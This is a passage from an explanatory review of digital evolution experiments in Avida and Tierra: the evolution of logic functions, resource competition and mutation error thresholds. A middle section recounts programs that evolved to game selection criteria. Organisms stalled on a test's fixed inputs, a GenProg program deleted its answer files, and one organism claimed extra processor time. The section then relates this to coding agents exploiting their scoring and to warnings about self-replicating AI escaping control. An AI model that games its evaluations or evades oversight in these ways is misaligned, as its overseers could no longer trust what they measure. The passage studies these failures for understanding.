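| Copies itself faster | 1 | 170 | 1.11 |
| Performs a function worth 2 | 2 | 209 | 1.81 |
| Performs two functions worth 2 each | 4 | 229 | 3.30 |
| Performs a function worth 32 | 32 | 289 | 20.9 |

A function worth 2 gives a net benefit as long as it adds fewer than 189 steps. Rewards multiply, so another function helps an organism that already has several as much as it helps one that has none. Improvements in copying still help, but much less than the rewards do. Genome length makes little difference, because longer genomes get proportionally more time, as they do in Tierra when the slicer's exponent is 1.

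Avida updates an organism's merit when it divides, not when it performs a function, and both parent and offspring start their next cycle with the new value. Ofria and Wilke give two reasons for this. Newborns with a low starting speed might never get far enough to perform a function, and a mutant that performed functions without ever dividing could otherwise take most of the processor time.

### The nine functions

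In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used this system to study how evolution produces a feature that needs many parts working together. They rewarded organisms for performing nine logic functions on 32-bit numbers. Avida's language had 26 instructions, and only one of them, `nand`, was a logic operation. It compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 0 where both have a 1, and 1 everywhere else. An organism had to build the other functions by combining `nand` with instructions that move numbers around.

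The table shows what each function gives for the strings A = 0011 and B = 0101. The reward is 2^n, where n is the minimum number of `nand` operations needed to compute the function.

| Function | Result | Fewest `nand` operations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT (of A) | 1100 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | 1110 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | 0001 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N (A or not B) | 1011 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | 0111 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N (A and not B) | 0010 | 3 | 8 |
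| NOR | 1000 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | 0110 | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 1001 | 5 | 32 |

EQU, short for "equals", gives a 1 wherever the two strings agree. One way to compute it begins with A `nand` B, which is 1110. Applying `nand` to that result and A gives 1101, and applying it to that result and B gives 1011. The `nand` of 1101 and 1011 is 0110, which is XOR, and the `nand` of XOR with itself is 1001, which is EQU. A program that already computes XOR is therefore one operation short of EQU, though it also has to keep each intermediate result in the right register. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions and couldn't reproduce.

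An organism earned a reward only if all 32 bits of its output were correct, and only once per function in its lifetime. Avida did not check how the organism had produced the output.

Each population began with 3,600 copies of the ancestor. Of the ancestor's 50 instructions, 15 did the copying and 35 were filler that did nothing. Each copied instruction had a 1 in 400 chance of being replaced with a random one, and each birth also carried a 5% chance of an insertion and a 5% chance of a deletion, for an average of 0.225 mutations per birth in the ancestor. No single mutation could give the ancestor even the simplest function. A run lasted 100,000 updates, or about 15,900 generations at the ancestor's speed. An update is the time in which the average organism executes 30 instructions.

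### How EQU evolved, and the harmful mutations on the way

EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In one of these, Lenski and colleagues traced the line of descent from the ancestor to the most common genotype at the end. The line contained 344 steps (births at which the offspring differed from its parent), and EQU appeared at step 111. Of the first 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it.

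Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3%, and may have spread only because a useful mutation occurred soon afterwards in the same genome. Two reduced it by more than half. One of these, at step 110, destroyed the NAND function, and only two organisms ever had that genotype. In one of their offspring, the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the step 110 mutation in the first genotype that performed EQU, it lost that function, so the harmful mutation had been necessary in that genome.

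They checked the other populations for the same pattern. In five of the 23, the step just before EQU was harmful, and reversing it removed EQU in three of those. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) compared ordinary populations with ones in which they blocked harmful mutations. The ordinary populations evolved higher fitness because some harmful mutations led to improvements that the population couldn't otherwise reach.

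In *Evolution*, a commentary from outside the Avida group, Barton and Zuidema (2003) found this less surprising than it looks. Suppose a harmful mutation arises at rate μ₁ and lowers fitness by a fraction s. Its carriers last about 1/s generations. If a second mutation that makes the pair useful arises at rate μ₂, the pair appears at a rate of about μ₁μ₂/s. In the 2003 experiment, copying changed a given instruction into a specific other one about once in 10,000 times. If the first mutation halves fitness, a specific pair should appear about twice in 100 million births. A run had roughly 57 million births, so a population that kept a suitable genome throughout would produce the pair about once. With mutation rates a thousand times lower, the pair would be a million times rarer. Barton and Zuidema point out that rates per site in most real organisms are too low for this to happen often. They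 also note that Avida's organisms are asexual, so a favourable pair stays together once it has formed.

To find out how many parts EQU needed, Lenski and colleagues replaced each instruction in turn with one that did nothing. The first EQU genotype in the detailed case had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 destroyed the function. Of those 35, 27 had evolved since the ancestor, and 26 of these were in place before any organism performed EQU. Twenty-two of the 35 were also necessary for simpler functions.

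Across the 23 populations, the number of instructions necessary for EQU ranged from 17 to 43, with a median of 28. The lowest count is below the 19 instructions in the hand-written program, but that genome contained redundant code, and removing one instruction at a time doesn't detect instructions that have a backup. The last step to EQU was a single mutation in 19 populations and a double mutation in four. In 20 of the 23 cases, it also destroyed at least one simpler function, and it would have been harmful without the reward for EQU.

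### Did the rewards build in the result?

The researchers also ran ten populations in each of 36 environments that did not reward one or two of the eight simpler functions. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, so no single simpler function or pair of them was indispensable. Overall, it evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, or 34%, compared with 46% when all the functions were rewarded. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 13.

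Then they rewarded only EQU in 50 populations, and it never evolved. These populations produced more genotypes than those with all the rewards, about 21.5 million each on average against 12.2 million, because their genomes tended to be smaller and reproduced faster. Both figures are tiny beside the roughly 5.6 × 10^70 possible genomes of 50 instructions. The experiment didn't test rewarding just one to five simpler tasks along with EQU, so we don't know at what point EQU would have become unreachable.

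Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex feature that could evolve from simpler useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires complex features to evolve this way, and that in their control experiment the feature did not evolve when the simpler ones were not useful.

Ewert, Dembski and Marks (2009), who advocate intelligent design, took the objection further in *Evolutionary Synthesis of Nand Logic*. They describe the rewards as information about the target that Avida's designers put into the search. They report that Avida does worse without the rewarded steps, which agrees with the 2003 control, and that a simple evolutionary search with the same prior knowledge reached the target in far fewer instructions. This counts against Avida as an efficient way to find logic functions, but Lenski and colleagues built their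 experiment to trace how a complex function evolves, and speed mattered little for that.

The reply holds for the paper's claim that mutation and selection can produce a complex function without anyone specifying the route, if simpler functions are useful and share parts with it. The 23 populations reached EQU by different routes and, according to Ofria and Wilke, with 23 different programs. But the experiment doesn't show how often such a series of useful simpler functions exists in nature or in any other environment, since the researchers made this one by hand. Barton and Zuidema call the availability of an uphill path the crucial issue, and in Avida the table of rewards largely determines in advance whether one exists.

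Another problem is the size of the rewards. Nelson and Sanford (2011), in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, point out that the smallest reward doubles an organism's fitness and that all nine together multiply it by 33,554,432. In their runs with the default rewards, fitness rose about 20 million times in 10,000 generations. They compare this with an experiment in which *E. coli* improved by about 48% over the same number of generations. When they gave every function the same small reward, no functions became established with rewards of 7.5% or less, and about half did with rewards of 20%.

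Nelson and Sanford conclude that selection can't act on small advantages in Avida, and they warn that the same may be true of living things. Part of the effect probably comes from their copying error rate, which was 0.75% per instruction, three times that of the 2003 experiment. At that rate, a function that depends on ten instructions breaks in about 7% of births, which nearly cancels a 7.5% reward. The threshold should be lower where copying is more accurate, so 7.5% is not a general limit on natural selection. Still, their result shows that Avida's success with complex functions depended on large rewards as well as on rewarding simpler functions along the way.

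### Limited resources and coexisting types

In the 2003 experiment, an organism got the same reward for a function however many others performed it, so the best genotype could displace all the others, and over time one line of descent took over. Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, changed this by attaching a limited resource to each of the nine functions. An organism that performed a function used up some of its resource and left less for the next. If ten organisms share 100 units equally, each gets 10, but each gets only 1 if a hundred organisms share them. A rare type that uses a neglected resource therefore does well until it becomes common.

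Chow and colleagues ran populations of 3,000 organisms and removed the grid, so a newborn could replace any organism. They supplied all nine resources at the same rate and varied that rate from 0.1 to 100,000 units per update, with 25 runs at each setting. They counted species by ancestry, grouping organisms separated by few mutational steps.

The number of species was highest at intermediate rates of resource supply, and it levelled off over time. No run ended with more than six species. In one run with six, one species lived mainly on a single resource while another used five, and each species used more of at least one resource than any other species did. With mutation switched off, the community was stable, and a species that the researchers reintroduced in small numbers grew back. This is good evidence that competition for the resources kept the species together, and that they weren't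 coexisting only because they hadn't yet had time to displace each other. Ray's comparison of host communities with and without parasites had not ruled out that second explanation.

Diversity fell when resources were very scarce or very abundant. When they were scarce, performing a function used more processor time than it gained, and the organisms lived on the basic allowance of processor time that Avida gives each of them. When resources were abundant, the organisms could not use them up, so rare types had no advantage and the fastest-reproducing type took over. The later simulation in *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* also ended with about one type when supply was high, but its diversity did not drop when supply was low. Avida's drop at low supply depends on the basic allowance, so models built differently need not show it.

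The experiment had no predators, parasites or separate habitats, so several limited resources were enough to split one ancestor into lasting species. Nobody had planned how the species would divide up the nine resources, but Chow and colleagues had chosen those resources, and the species couldn't add new ones.

### What the experimenters gained and gave up

Avida made digital evolution much easier to test. Researchers could repeat a run 50 times with different random numbers, or change one reward while holding everything else constant. They could also recover every ancestor of a successful organism, undo one of its mutations and run the result in isolation. Ofria and Wilke estimate that a desktop computer of the time could take 10,000 organisms through 20,000 generations in a day, whereas a similar experiment with bacteria had taken more than a decade.

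An Avida organism must still copy itself, as in Tierra, so the experimenter does not impose all of the selection. But the experimenter chooses which tasks to reward, and the rewards are so large that they dominate fitness. Adami and Brown wrote in 1994 that the task was "entirely at the control of the experimenter". *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), a paper on self-copying programs that cooperate, likewise describes Avida's rewards as "exogenously defined". Even so, organisms sometimes earned rewards or passed tests in ways that the experimenters had not intended.

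Ray had predicted that artificial selection could never be as creative as natural selection, and Avida's results bear on that prediction but don't settle it. The rewards led to logic functions that no Tierra run had produced, in programs that nobody designed. None of the experiments above produced anything like Tierra's parasites or cheats, but this can't be attributed to the rewards, because Avida's separate memories ruled out the shared code that those organisms depended on. A fair test would have to change the type of selection while keeping access to neighbours' code the same.

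Experimenters can restore some of that access, usually by adding an instruction that lets an organism insert its offspring into another organism's memory, where the offspring runs on the host's processor time. Unlike 45aaa, such a parasite slows its host down or kills it. In later experiments, hosts and these parasites evolved together.

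## How did evolving programs get round the experimenters' selection criteria?

To reward a function or remove organisms that fail a test, an experimenter has to rely on a measurement. In both Avida and Tierra, organisms evolved that did well on the measurement without having the property it was meant to track. The best-known case arose when Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, tried to stop a population from getting faster.

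### Ofria's attempt to hold replication rates constant

Ofria was studying how organisms evolve at high mutation rates. A lineage can then gain either by performing tasks, which raises its merit and therefore its speed, or by having a genome that mutations are less likely to damage. He wanted to study resistance to damage alone, so he tried to keep replication rates from rising.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which Ofria co-wrote with many others, gives the only detailed account of what followed. He set Avida to pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system eliminated it. Otherwise it stayed in the population. This let through mutants that were slower or couldn't copy themselves at all, but they should have done no harm, because faster organisms would soon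 outbreed them.

Replication rates stayed level at first and then started to rise. Ofria eventually found that he had been giving organisms the same input numbers in every test, while organisms in the population received random ones. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they read the test's numbers. The system recorded them as not replicating and let them into the population, where they read other numbers, performed tasks and copied themselves quickly.

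An Avida organism's behaviour can depend on the numbers it reads, so a mutation can make it stall on some numbers and run normally on others. Stalling on a number that seldom comes up does the organism little harm. If that number happens to be the one in the test, stalling protects every later mutation that speeds the organism up, without the program having to identify the test.

The rule may have helped to preserve this stalling. If Avida measured parents with the same fixed inputs, a parent that stalled in the test would have had a measured rate of zero. Any offspring that copied itself in the test would then have counted as faster, and the system would have eliminated it. The published account doesn't explain how Avida obtained the parent's rate, so this is only a possibility.

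### Random inputs, and organisms that performed tasks only sometimes

Ofria then drew the test's inputs from the same random distribution that organisms met in the population, so stalling on particular numbers no longer helped them pass. According to the collection, this helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms now performed the rewarded tasks at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test. If it passed, it could perform the task in the population and replicate faster.

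A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why this could pay. Suppose a task doubles an organism's speed, and the organism performs it with probability p, so its average speed is 1 + p times that of rivals that never perform it. Suppose also that a share m of births carry a mutation. Only those newborns go to the test, and it eliminates each of them with probability p. The lineage then grows at about

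(1 + p)(1 − mp)

times its rivals' rate. With p = 1/2, this is greater than 1 as long as fewer than two-thirds of births carry a mutation. Exact copies of an organism that has passed never face the test, so a lineage can win more from its extra speed than it loses to the test.

If every newborn were tested, the product would be 1 − p², and the lineage would grow more slowly than its rivals. But testing every newborn wouldn't stop organisms from benefiting from a task with a large reward. If a task made an organism 32 times as fast and the organism performed it half the time, its average speed would be 16.5 times that of its rivals. After losing half its offspring to the test, it would still have a growth rate 8.25 times theirs.

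Ofria finally solved the problem when he stopped relying on a separate test and instead tracked replication rates along each lineage. The system then eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. An organism could no longer gain by replicating slowly at one moment and fast at another, because the system measured the same speed that would have helped it spread.

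The collection doesn't include genomes, measurements or the number of runs for this case. Ofria's account is first-hand, and each step makes sense given how Avida works, but readers can't check it from the published description the way they can follow a Tierran program's listing.

### A Tierran organism that got paid for empty memory

One case from Tierra comes with a code listing. After a run of fifteen billion instructions, which he did not otherwise examine in detail, Ray looked at one organism and found that it received twice the processor time its genome entitled it to.

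Ray had set each organism's slice of processor time equal to its size, so that neither short nor long genomes would have an advantage. But Tierra measured size by the organism's memory block, which usually matches the length of its genome. This organism had a genome of 36 instructions in a block of 72, so it received twice the processor time intended for a genome of its length. The automatic naming system also counted the empty half of the block, which is why the organism is called 72etq.

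The doubling depends on one instruction, which shifts the bits of a number one place to the left. After 72etq measures itself and gets 36, it uses this instruction to turn 36 into 72, and then requests that many locations of memory. Its daughter's genome fills only half of the block, but the scheduler gives the daughter 72 steps in each turn from then on.

The organism also uses the doubled number to count the instructions it still has to copy, so an unchanged copying loop would copy 72 instructions. The evolved loop copies three instructions on each pass but lowers the count by six. Five of those reductions come from the ordinary instruction for subtracting one. The sixth comes from an instruction that flips the lowest bit of the count, which subtracts one because that bit is always 1 at that point. After 12 passes the count reaches zero, and the organism has copied exactly 36 instructions.

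According to Ray, the ancestor's copy loop uses ten steps per instruction copied, and 72etq's uses six, one of them for the extra subtractions. The table shows what this means per turn. It leaves out the steps outside the loop, and the organism in the middle row is hypothetical.

| Organism | Steps per turn | Steps to copy the genome | Turns needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor, 80 instructions | 80 | 800 | 10 |
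| 36 instructions, no doubling | 36 | 180 | 5 |
| 72etq, 36 instructions in a block of 72 | 72 | 216 | 3 |

Most of the improvement over the ancestor comes from copying three instructions per pass through the loop, so the program tests the count and jumps back less often. The doubling reduces the time from five turns to three.

Ray doesn't explain how the doubling evolved, and he marvelled that random bit flips could have produced such an intricate loop. The loop may not have needed to appear all at once. An organism that doubled its block but not its subtractions would take 360 steps to copy 72 instructions at five steps each. At 72 steps per turn, that is five turns, the same as before. The doubling alone would have made little difference to its speed, and later changes to the count could have turned it into an advantage. The shift instruction was available, and in one run Ray found organisms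 that used it to measure themselves correctly. They had lost the marker at the end of their genome, so they measured the distance from the start to a marker in the middle and doubled it.

With the extra memory, a soup holds only half as many of these organisms. But the extra memory does little harm to the organism itself, because in a full soup the reaper makes room for the larger block by killing other organisms.

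Ray's rule went wrong because requesting memory took fewer steps than filling it. He could have removed the advantage by basing the slice on the number of instructions an organism had actually copied into its daughter. An organism would then have had to copy 72 instructions to earn 72 steps, and the table shows why it would have gained nothing.

### Doubled genomes in Avida

Avida populations also evolved an unplanned way to double their genomes, using a loophole in the copying routine rather than in a selection rule. Reviewers of a paper on sexual reproduction and genetic architecture noticed that some of its data fell into two groups. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, populations in one group had genomes of about 50 instructions, the same length as the ancestor's, while those in the other had genomes about twice as long.

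The standard ancestor copies one instruction on each pass of its loop, then checks whether that was the last one in its genome. A mutation can insert a second copy instruction into the loop, so that the organism checks only after every two copies. If the genome has an even number of instructions, a check still comes right after the last one is copied. If the genome has 51, the checks come after 50 copies and after 52, so neither comes right after the last instruction. The organism then copies its genome a second time and stops after 102 copies, when a check does come right after the last instruction.

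The ancestor's check works only if the organism copies one instruction per pass, and Avida did not enforce this. Like Ofria's test, the check ran only at particular moments and missed what happened between them. But doubling the genome did not defeat any goal the researchers had set, and the collection lists the case among similarities to biology, where whole genomes sometimes duplicate too.

### Why this happens without foresight

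In each case, the selection rule measured a different property from the one the experimenter cared about. Ofria cared about speed in the population, but his rule measured speed in the test. Ray cared about genome length, but his scheduler used block size. Selection on either property has the same effect as long as the two change together. But if an inherited change can alter one without the other, selection favours programs that do well on the measured property, even if this defeats the purpose of the rule.

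A test can fail as Ofria's did only if organisms behave differently inside and outside it, the difference is heritable, and the trait it penalises brings an advantage outside it. Performing tasks in Avida brings a very large advantage, so selection strongly favoured any mutant that kept performing them and still passed the test. If speed had brought no advantage, selection would not have favoured mutants that hid it, and Ofria would not have needed the test.

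The system removed the mutants that replicated fast in the test and kept those that didn't. No organism stalled on the test's numbers in order to pass, and none changed its behaviour after meeting the test. Because selection acts only on immediate effects, it can also harm a population later. When researchers let Avida organisms evolve their own mutation rates, they expected adaptation to improve. Instead, as the collection recounts, evolution switched mutation off, because most mutations are harmful in the short run, and the populations lost the variation they needed to adapt later.

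Programs that don't copy themselves can also get round selection criteria. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, favours programs that pass more tests. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests of whether the output was in order, it produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched files containing the correct answers. One program deleted those files, and the scoring routine then gave perfect marks to it and all the other candidates. Unlike Ofria's organisms and 72etq, this program changed part of the system that measured it.

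Whether such an outcome counts as cheating depends on what the experimenter wanted. In another experiment, researchers rewarded digital organisms for following a trail of nutrients and penalised them for leaving it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step too many. In one run, an organism evolved that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end. It used a regularity in the set-up, much as Ofria's organisms used fixed inputs, and its counter would presumably fail on a longer trail. The collection still lists it as a legitimate solution, because it followed the trail as the researchers had wanted.

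### Is "deception" the right word?

Biologists use words like "mimicry" without implying intent. A harmless insect that looks like a wasp deceives birds in the sense that they respond to it as they would to a wasp, and its ancestors left more offspring as a result. Ofria's first set of organisms was deceptive in the same sense. Their behaviour in the test led the system to treat fast replicators as slow ones, so they spread. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* compares them to animals that play dead in front of a predator.

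"Deception" is a much less accurate word for what the organisms that performed tasks at random did. They behaved the same way in the test as in the population, so each test result was a fair sample of their behavior, and Ofria's mistake was to rely on a single sample. The word isn't very accurate for 72etq either, because 72etq did occupy the 72 locations for which the scheduler gave it processor time.

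In everyday use, deception also implies that the deceiver knows the truth and wants someone else to believe something false. No Avida organism had any representation of Ofria or of the purpose of his test. The collection's heading for the story, "Learning to Play Dumb on the Test", and its use of "recognize" for the organisms' response to the inputs both suggest that the organisms knowingly deceived him. This matters because someone who thinks that only an intelligent program could defeat a test may not check a simple program. A coding agent that exploits its own scoring is a different case, since it can choose an action for the effect it expects.

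### How common are such cases?

The organisers used mailing lists for digital evolution researchers to ask for anecdotes. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. People with nothing surprising to report had little reason to write in, and the organisers then picked the best stories. The collection therefore shows that such surprises happen in many different systems, but it can't be used to estimate what share of experiments they affect.

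The organisers conclude that the number and variety of the stories suggest surprise is common in digital evolution. They say its most common source is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. This may well be true, but it rests on the organisers' experience of the field, because the anecdotes come with no count of the experiments that went as planned. They propose a survey of researchers to measure how often surprises occur.

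They also rightly point out a bias in the other direction. When evolution exploits a bug, researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version, so journal readers would rarely learn of it. Researchers can also miss cases themselves. The doubled Avida genomes were found because reviewers questioned a pattern in the data, and Ray found 72etq by examining one organism from a run he had mostly left alone. These outcomes are probably more common than journals suggest, though a collection of favourite stories exaggerates their frequency.

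In most of the stories about faulty criteria, the researchers eventually closed the loophole. Ofria needed three attempts. The GenProg researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the scoring or forbidding certain behaviour. They could do this because they noticed the problem, controlled the whole system and could start again. The organisers advise researchers to look for ways a program could exploit their set-up before they run the experiment, and to be especially careful where safety is at stake.

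### Rainey's warning about AI

Paul Rainey, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, cites Ofria's organisms as a warning about AI systems that copy themselves with variation and so take part in natural selection. In an opinion piece for the magazine *Max Planck Research*, Rainey (2023) argues that controlling the environment so that only systems that benefit humanity survive may not keep them safe, because self-replicating systems can evolve in directions that are hard to control or even predict.

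The example supports part of his argument fairly well. Ofria completely controlled a small artificial world and wanted to block a single, easily measured trait, yet his first two attempts failed against programs of a few dozen instructions. Selection can exploit a gap between the measure and the goal even when the programs have no intelligence. A trait like "benefits humanity" would be far harder to measure, and the gap would probably be wider.

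But Rainey ends the story with the organisms that performed tasks at random and leaves out the change that worked. In the full account, Ofria loses control of a trait, then regains it by measuring the trait where it affects reproduction. The full account is more hopeful than Rainey's, but it offers limited reassurance outside a simulator. Ofria could observe every organism and delete any of them immediately, and nobody could do that with programs that had spread across other people's computers.

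Rainey himself stresses that Ofria's organisms are "a far cry from the sophistication of current AI systems". How they reproduce may be a more important difference, because Avida's organisms copy themselves. In a journal article of the same year, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) notes that for an AI device to have offspring, people would have to copy its contents to a new one. His warning therefore applies to systems that somebody would first have to build, or to arrangements in which people do the copying.

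## How much copying error can a self-copying program stand?

When a program evolves a way around a rule, its descendants keep that ability only if they inherit the code intact. Copying errors supply the variation that evolution needs, but they also damage working code, and a longer genome has more code that can be damaged. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the highest error rate that selection can make up for.

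### The error threshold

Suppose that copying changes each instruction with probability u, independently of the others. The chance that a genome of L instructions comes through unchanged is then

Q = (1 − u)^L

which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. Q is the organism's copy fidelity, the share of its offspring that are exact copies. Suppose also that the organism reproduces σ times as fast as its rivals, that every error turns a copy into one of those rivals, and that no error ever turns a rival back. For each offspring that a rival leaves, the organism leaves σ offspring, of which σQ are exact copies. Its type persists only if

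σQ > 1, or roughly L < ln σ / u

The error threshold is the error rate at which σQ falls to 1. Above that rate, the type disappears even though it reproduces fastest, because errors turn its offspring into rivals faster than it can replace them.

Because of the logarithm, the maximum genome length rises slowly with speed. At one error per 1,000 instructions, a type twice as fast as its rivals can have a genome of at most about 690 instructions, and a type four times as fast can have about 1,390. Halving the error rate doubles the limit in both cases.

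This table uses the lowest and highest copying error rates in Tierra's usual range. Its last column gives the smallest σ with which a genome of each length could persist at the highest rate.

| Genome length | Exact copies, 1 error in 2,500 | Exact copies, 1 error in 1,000 | Speed advantage needed, 1 error in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 97% | 92% | 1.08 |
| 400 | 85% | 67% | 1.5 |
| 800 | 73% | 45% | 2.2 |
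| 1,400 | 57% | 25% | 4.1 |

The 80-instruction ancestor was therefore in no danger of being lost to copying errors. A genome ten times as long would need to reproduce more than twice as fast as its mutants to persist.

*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) shows that the best type becomes gradually rarer as the threshold approaches. Under the assumptions above, its share of the population settles at (σQ − 1)/(σ − 1). With σ = 3 and one error per 1,000 instructions copied, its share is 88% for a genome of 80 instructions, 51% for 400, 17% for 800, and zero beyond about 1,100.

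### Harmless mutations and background flips

The biggest omission is that many mutations do no harm. If a share α of mutations is harmful, the share of offspring that still work is about e^(−αuL), and the maximum length rises to ln σ / (αu). A genome in which half of all mutations are harmless can therefore be twice as long as one in which every mutation is harmful.

When Ray set the scheduler to favour large organisms, genomes usually grew to the upper hundreds of instructions and then levelled off, but in one run they passed 23,000. At one error per 2,500 instructions copied, only about one copy in 10,000 of such a genome would be exact. Either most of that genome could change without harm, or the error rate in that run was much lower. Ray doesn't give the rate. The usual plateau is close to the limit the simple formula gives for a type twice as fast as its rivals, but the error rates and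 speed advantages in those runs are unknown, so this may be a coincidence.

The formula also leaves out Tierra's background flips. At the ancestor's copying speed, about 30 of them hit a full soup in each round of reproduction. That number hardly depends on genome length, because longer organisms take longer to copy but fewer of them fit in the soup. Spread over 60,000 instructions, the flips do about as much damage as an extra copying error rate of 1 in 2,000. They do less if the organisms have evolved a faster copying loop.

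### Two Tierran communities that died out

Ray reports that two communities died after long runs, shortly after their dominant genomes had grown from lengths in the 400s to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. He had not lowered the mutation rate as the genomes grew. He thought it had probably become difficult for any genome to breed true, and that the genomes "may simply have 'melted.'"

The numbers support the first part of this. When background flips are counted, 12% to 35% of offspring in that range of lengths would have no mutations at the higher copying error rate, and 28% to 53% would have none at the lower one. For the ancestor, the figure is about 90%.

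But a population can lose its best genotype without dying out. Bull and colleagues distinguish an error catastrophe, in which a fit genotype gives way to a less fit one that mutations damage less often, from extinction, in which no genotype can replace itself. Extinction depends on how many working offspring an organism leaves in its lifetime, regardless of how well its rivals reproduce. Even if only 12% of offspring escape mutation, an organism with nine daughters leaves at least one unaltered on average. Tierra should also make extinction less likely as reproducing organisms become scarce, because the reaper kills only to free memory. With fewer births, the remaining organisms live longer and have more chances to reproduce.

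Ray's description of one community suggests that something besides random copying errors had gone wrong. After a chaotic period, only a few organisms could still reproduce, and their offspring were sterile. Random copying errors would probably have left some of those offspring fertile. Ray also observed that at the most chaotic times in communities with long genomes, no organism produced offspring that even matched its own length. A bit flip can't directly change a genome's length, so these organisms were probably measuring themselves wrongly or copying scrambled code.

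The formula assumes a fixed u, but in Tierra the copying routine is part of the genome. A mutation in that routine can make every later copy less accurate, even if the experimenter doesn't change the mutation rate. This could explain why the last organisms had only sterile offspring, though Ray didn't publish their code.

The small population may have contributed. A soup that holds hundreds of ancestors has room for only about 20 to 45 organisms with lengths of 700 to 1,400. In a population that small, the last good copy of a genome can easily disappear by chance, even when the mutation rate is below the error threshold. Biologists call the repeated loss of the best remaining genotype Muller's ratchet.

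A third community died abruptly when Ray raised the mutation rate to a high level. This is more direct evidence that mutation can kill a population, because he changed the rate himself, but he gives no figures for the rate. Repeating such runs while lowering the rate as the genomes grew would be a good test of his explanation for the other two deaths. If those communities survived, mutation probably killed the original two.

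### Slower organisms that beat faster ones

A program's rivals make copying errors too, so the type that leaves more working offspring wins. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, illustrate this with two strains in which every mutation is either harmless or lethal. One mutation in ten is harmless in strain A, and one in five is harmless in strain B, but A reproduces 1.5 times as fast. If 10% of offspring carry a mutation, A leaves about 1.37 working offspring and B leaves 0.92. If every offspring carries a mutation, A leaves 0.15 and B leaves 0.20, so B wins despite reproducing more slowly.

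For a general rule, let μ be the average number of mutations per copy, which is uL, and let α be the harmful share of mutations in each strain. B wins when

μ > ln(σ_A / σ_B) / (α_A − α_B)

Suppose program A copies itself 10% faster than program B, but 40% of A's mutations are harmful, compared with 20% of B's. B outcompetes A when the mutation rate is above 0.48 per copy. The error threshold is the special case in which every mutation harms A and none harms B.

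Wilke, Adami and their colleagues tested this in Avida in 2001. They took 40 strains and kept each for 1,000 generations in two environments that differed only in the mutation rate. The rates were 0.5 and 2 mutations per genome, according to *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* (Comas, Moya and González-Candelas, 2005), a later study that reused these organisms. Organisms from the low-rate environment generally reproduced faster. The researchers picked the 12 pairs with the largest differences in speed and had the members of each pair compete at a range of mutation rates. Without mutation, the faster member reproduced at least 50% faster in every pair, and more than ten times as fast in two of them.

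In all 12 pairs, the faster organism won at low mutation rates, and the slower one drove it extinct at high rates. Wilke and Adami call this survival of the flattest. The name comes from picturing fitness as height on a map where similar genotypes lie close together. The faster organism sits on a tall, narrow peak, where most mutations greatly reduce its offspring's fitness, while the slower one sits on a low, flat peak, where its mutants do nearly as well as it does.

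The mutation rate at which the winner changed ranged from about 0.9 to 3.6 per genome. In three pairs it was above 2, the rate at which the slower organisms had evolved, so the faster ones would have won even at that rate. The population at the high rate may have missed the faster genotype in those pairs, or been unable to reach it, in 1,000 generations. The contests show that robustness can outweigh speed, but not that it explains all of the difference in speed between the environments.

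Wilke and Adami say they did not understand well what made these genomes robust. Genomes did not need extra filler to become robust, since those of fixed length also became more robust at high mutation rates, usually by becoming slower. They suggest that the organisms evolved some redundancy and lost highly optimised functions.

When Comas and colleagues repeated the contests, slower organisms again won at high mutation rates, so the general result looks sound. The exact crossover, the mutation rate at which the winner of a given pair changes, is less certain. At the start of a contest, Avida gives every organism a random initial fitness so that they don't all reproduce at once. The original experiment used the same set of random values for every contest between a given pair. When Comas and colleagues drew new values each time, in populations of the original size, the crossover rose in eight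 pairs, stayed the same in two and fell in one. They found no clear pattern in the twelfth pair. They calculated that the average crossover rose from 1.4 to 2.0.

Comas and colleagues also doubt that the result applies to RNA viruses, the usual natural example, because those viruses typically have about one mutation per genome or fewer. Most of the crossovers occurred at higher mutation rates. Tierra's ancestor averages less than 0.1 copying errors per daughter, which is even further below the range in which Avida's slower organisms won. Tierran genomes of 1,000 instructions or more come closer to that range.

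### Why mutation rates evolve too low

A lineage can leave more working offspring by making fewer copying errors or by making its errors less harmful. The experimenters in 2001 had fixed the error rate, so their lineages could only make errors less harmful. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) let the error rate evolve in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*.

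The researchers first looked for the best fixed mutation rate. They placed populations of 3,600 Avida organisms, each with 100 instructions, in an environment that rewarded 77 logic functions. Each function an organism performed doubled its speed. They tested 15 mutation rates, from 0.00001 to 10 per genome, with 50 runs at each rate and about 15,000 generations per run. Final fitness was highest at about 4.6 mutations per genome.

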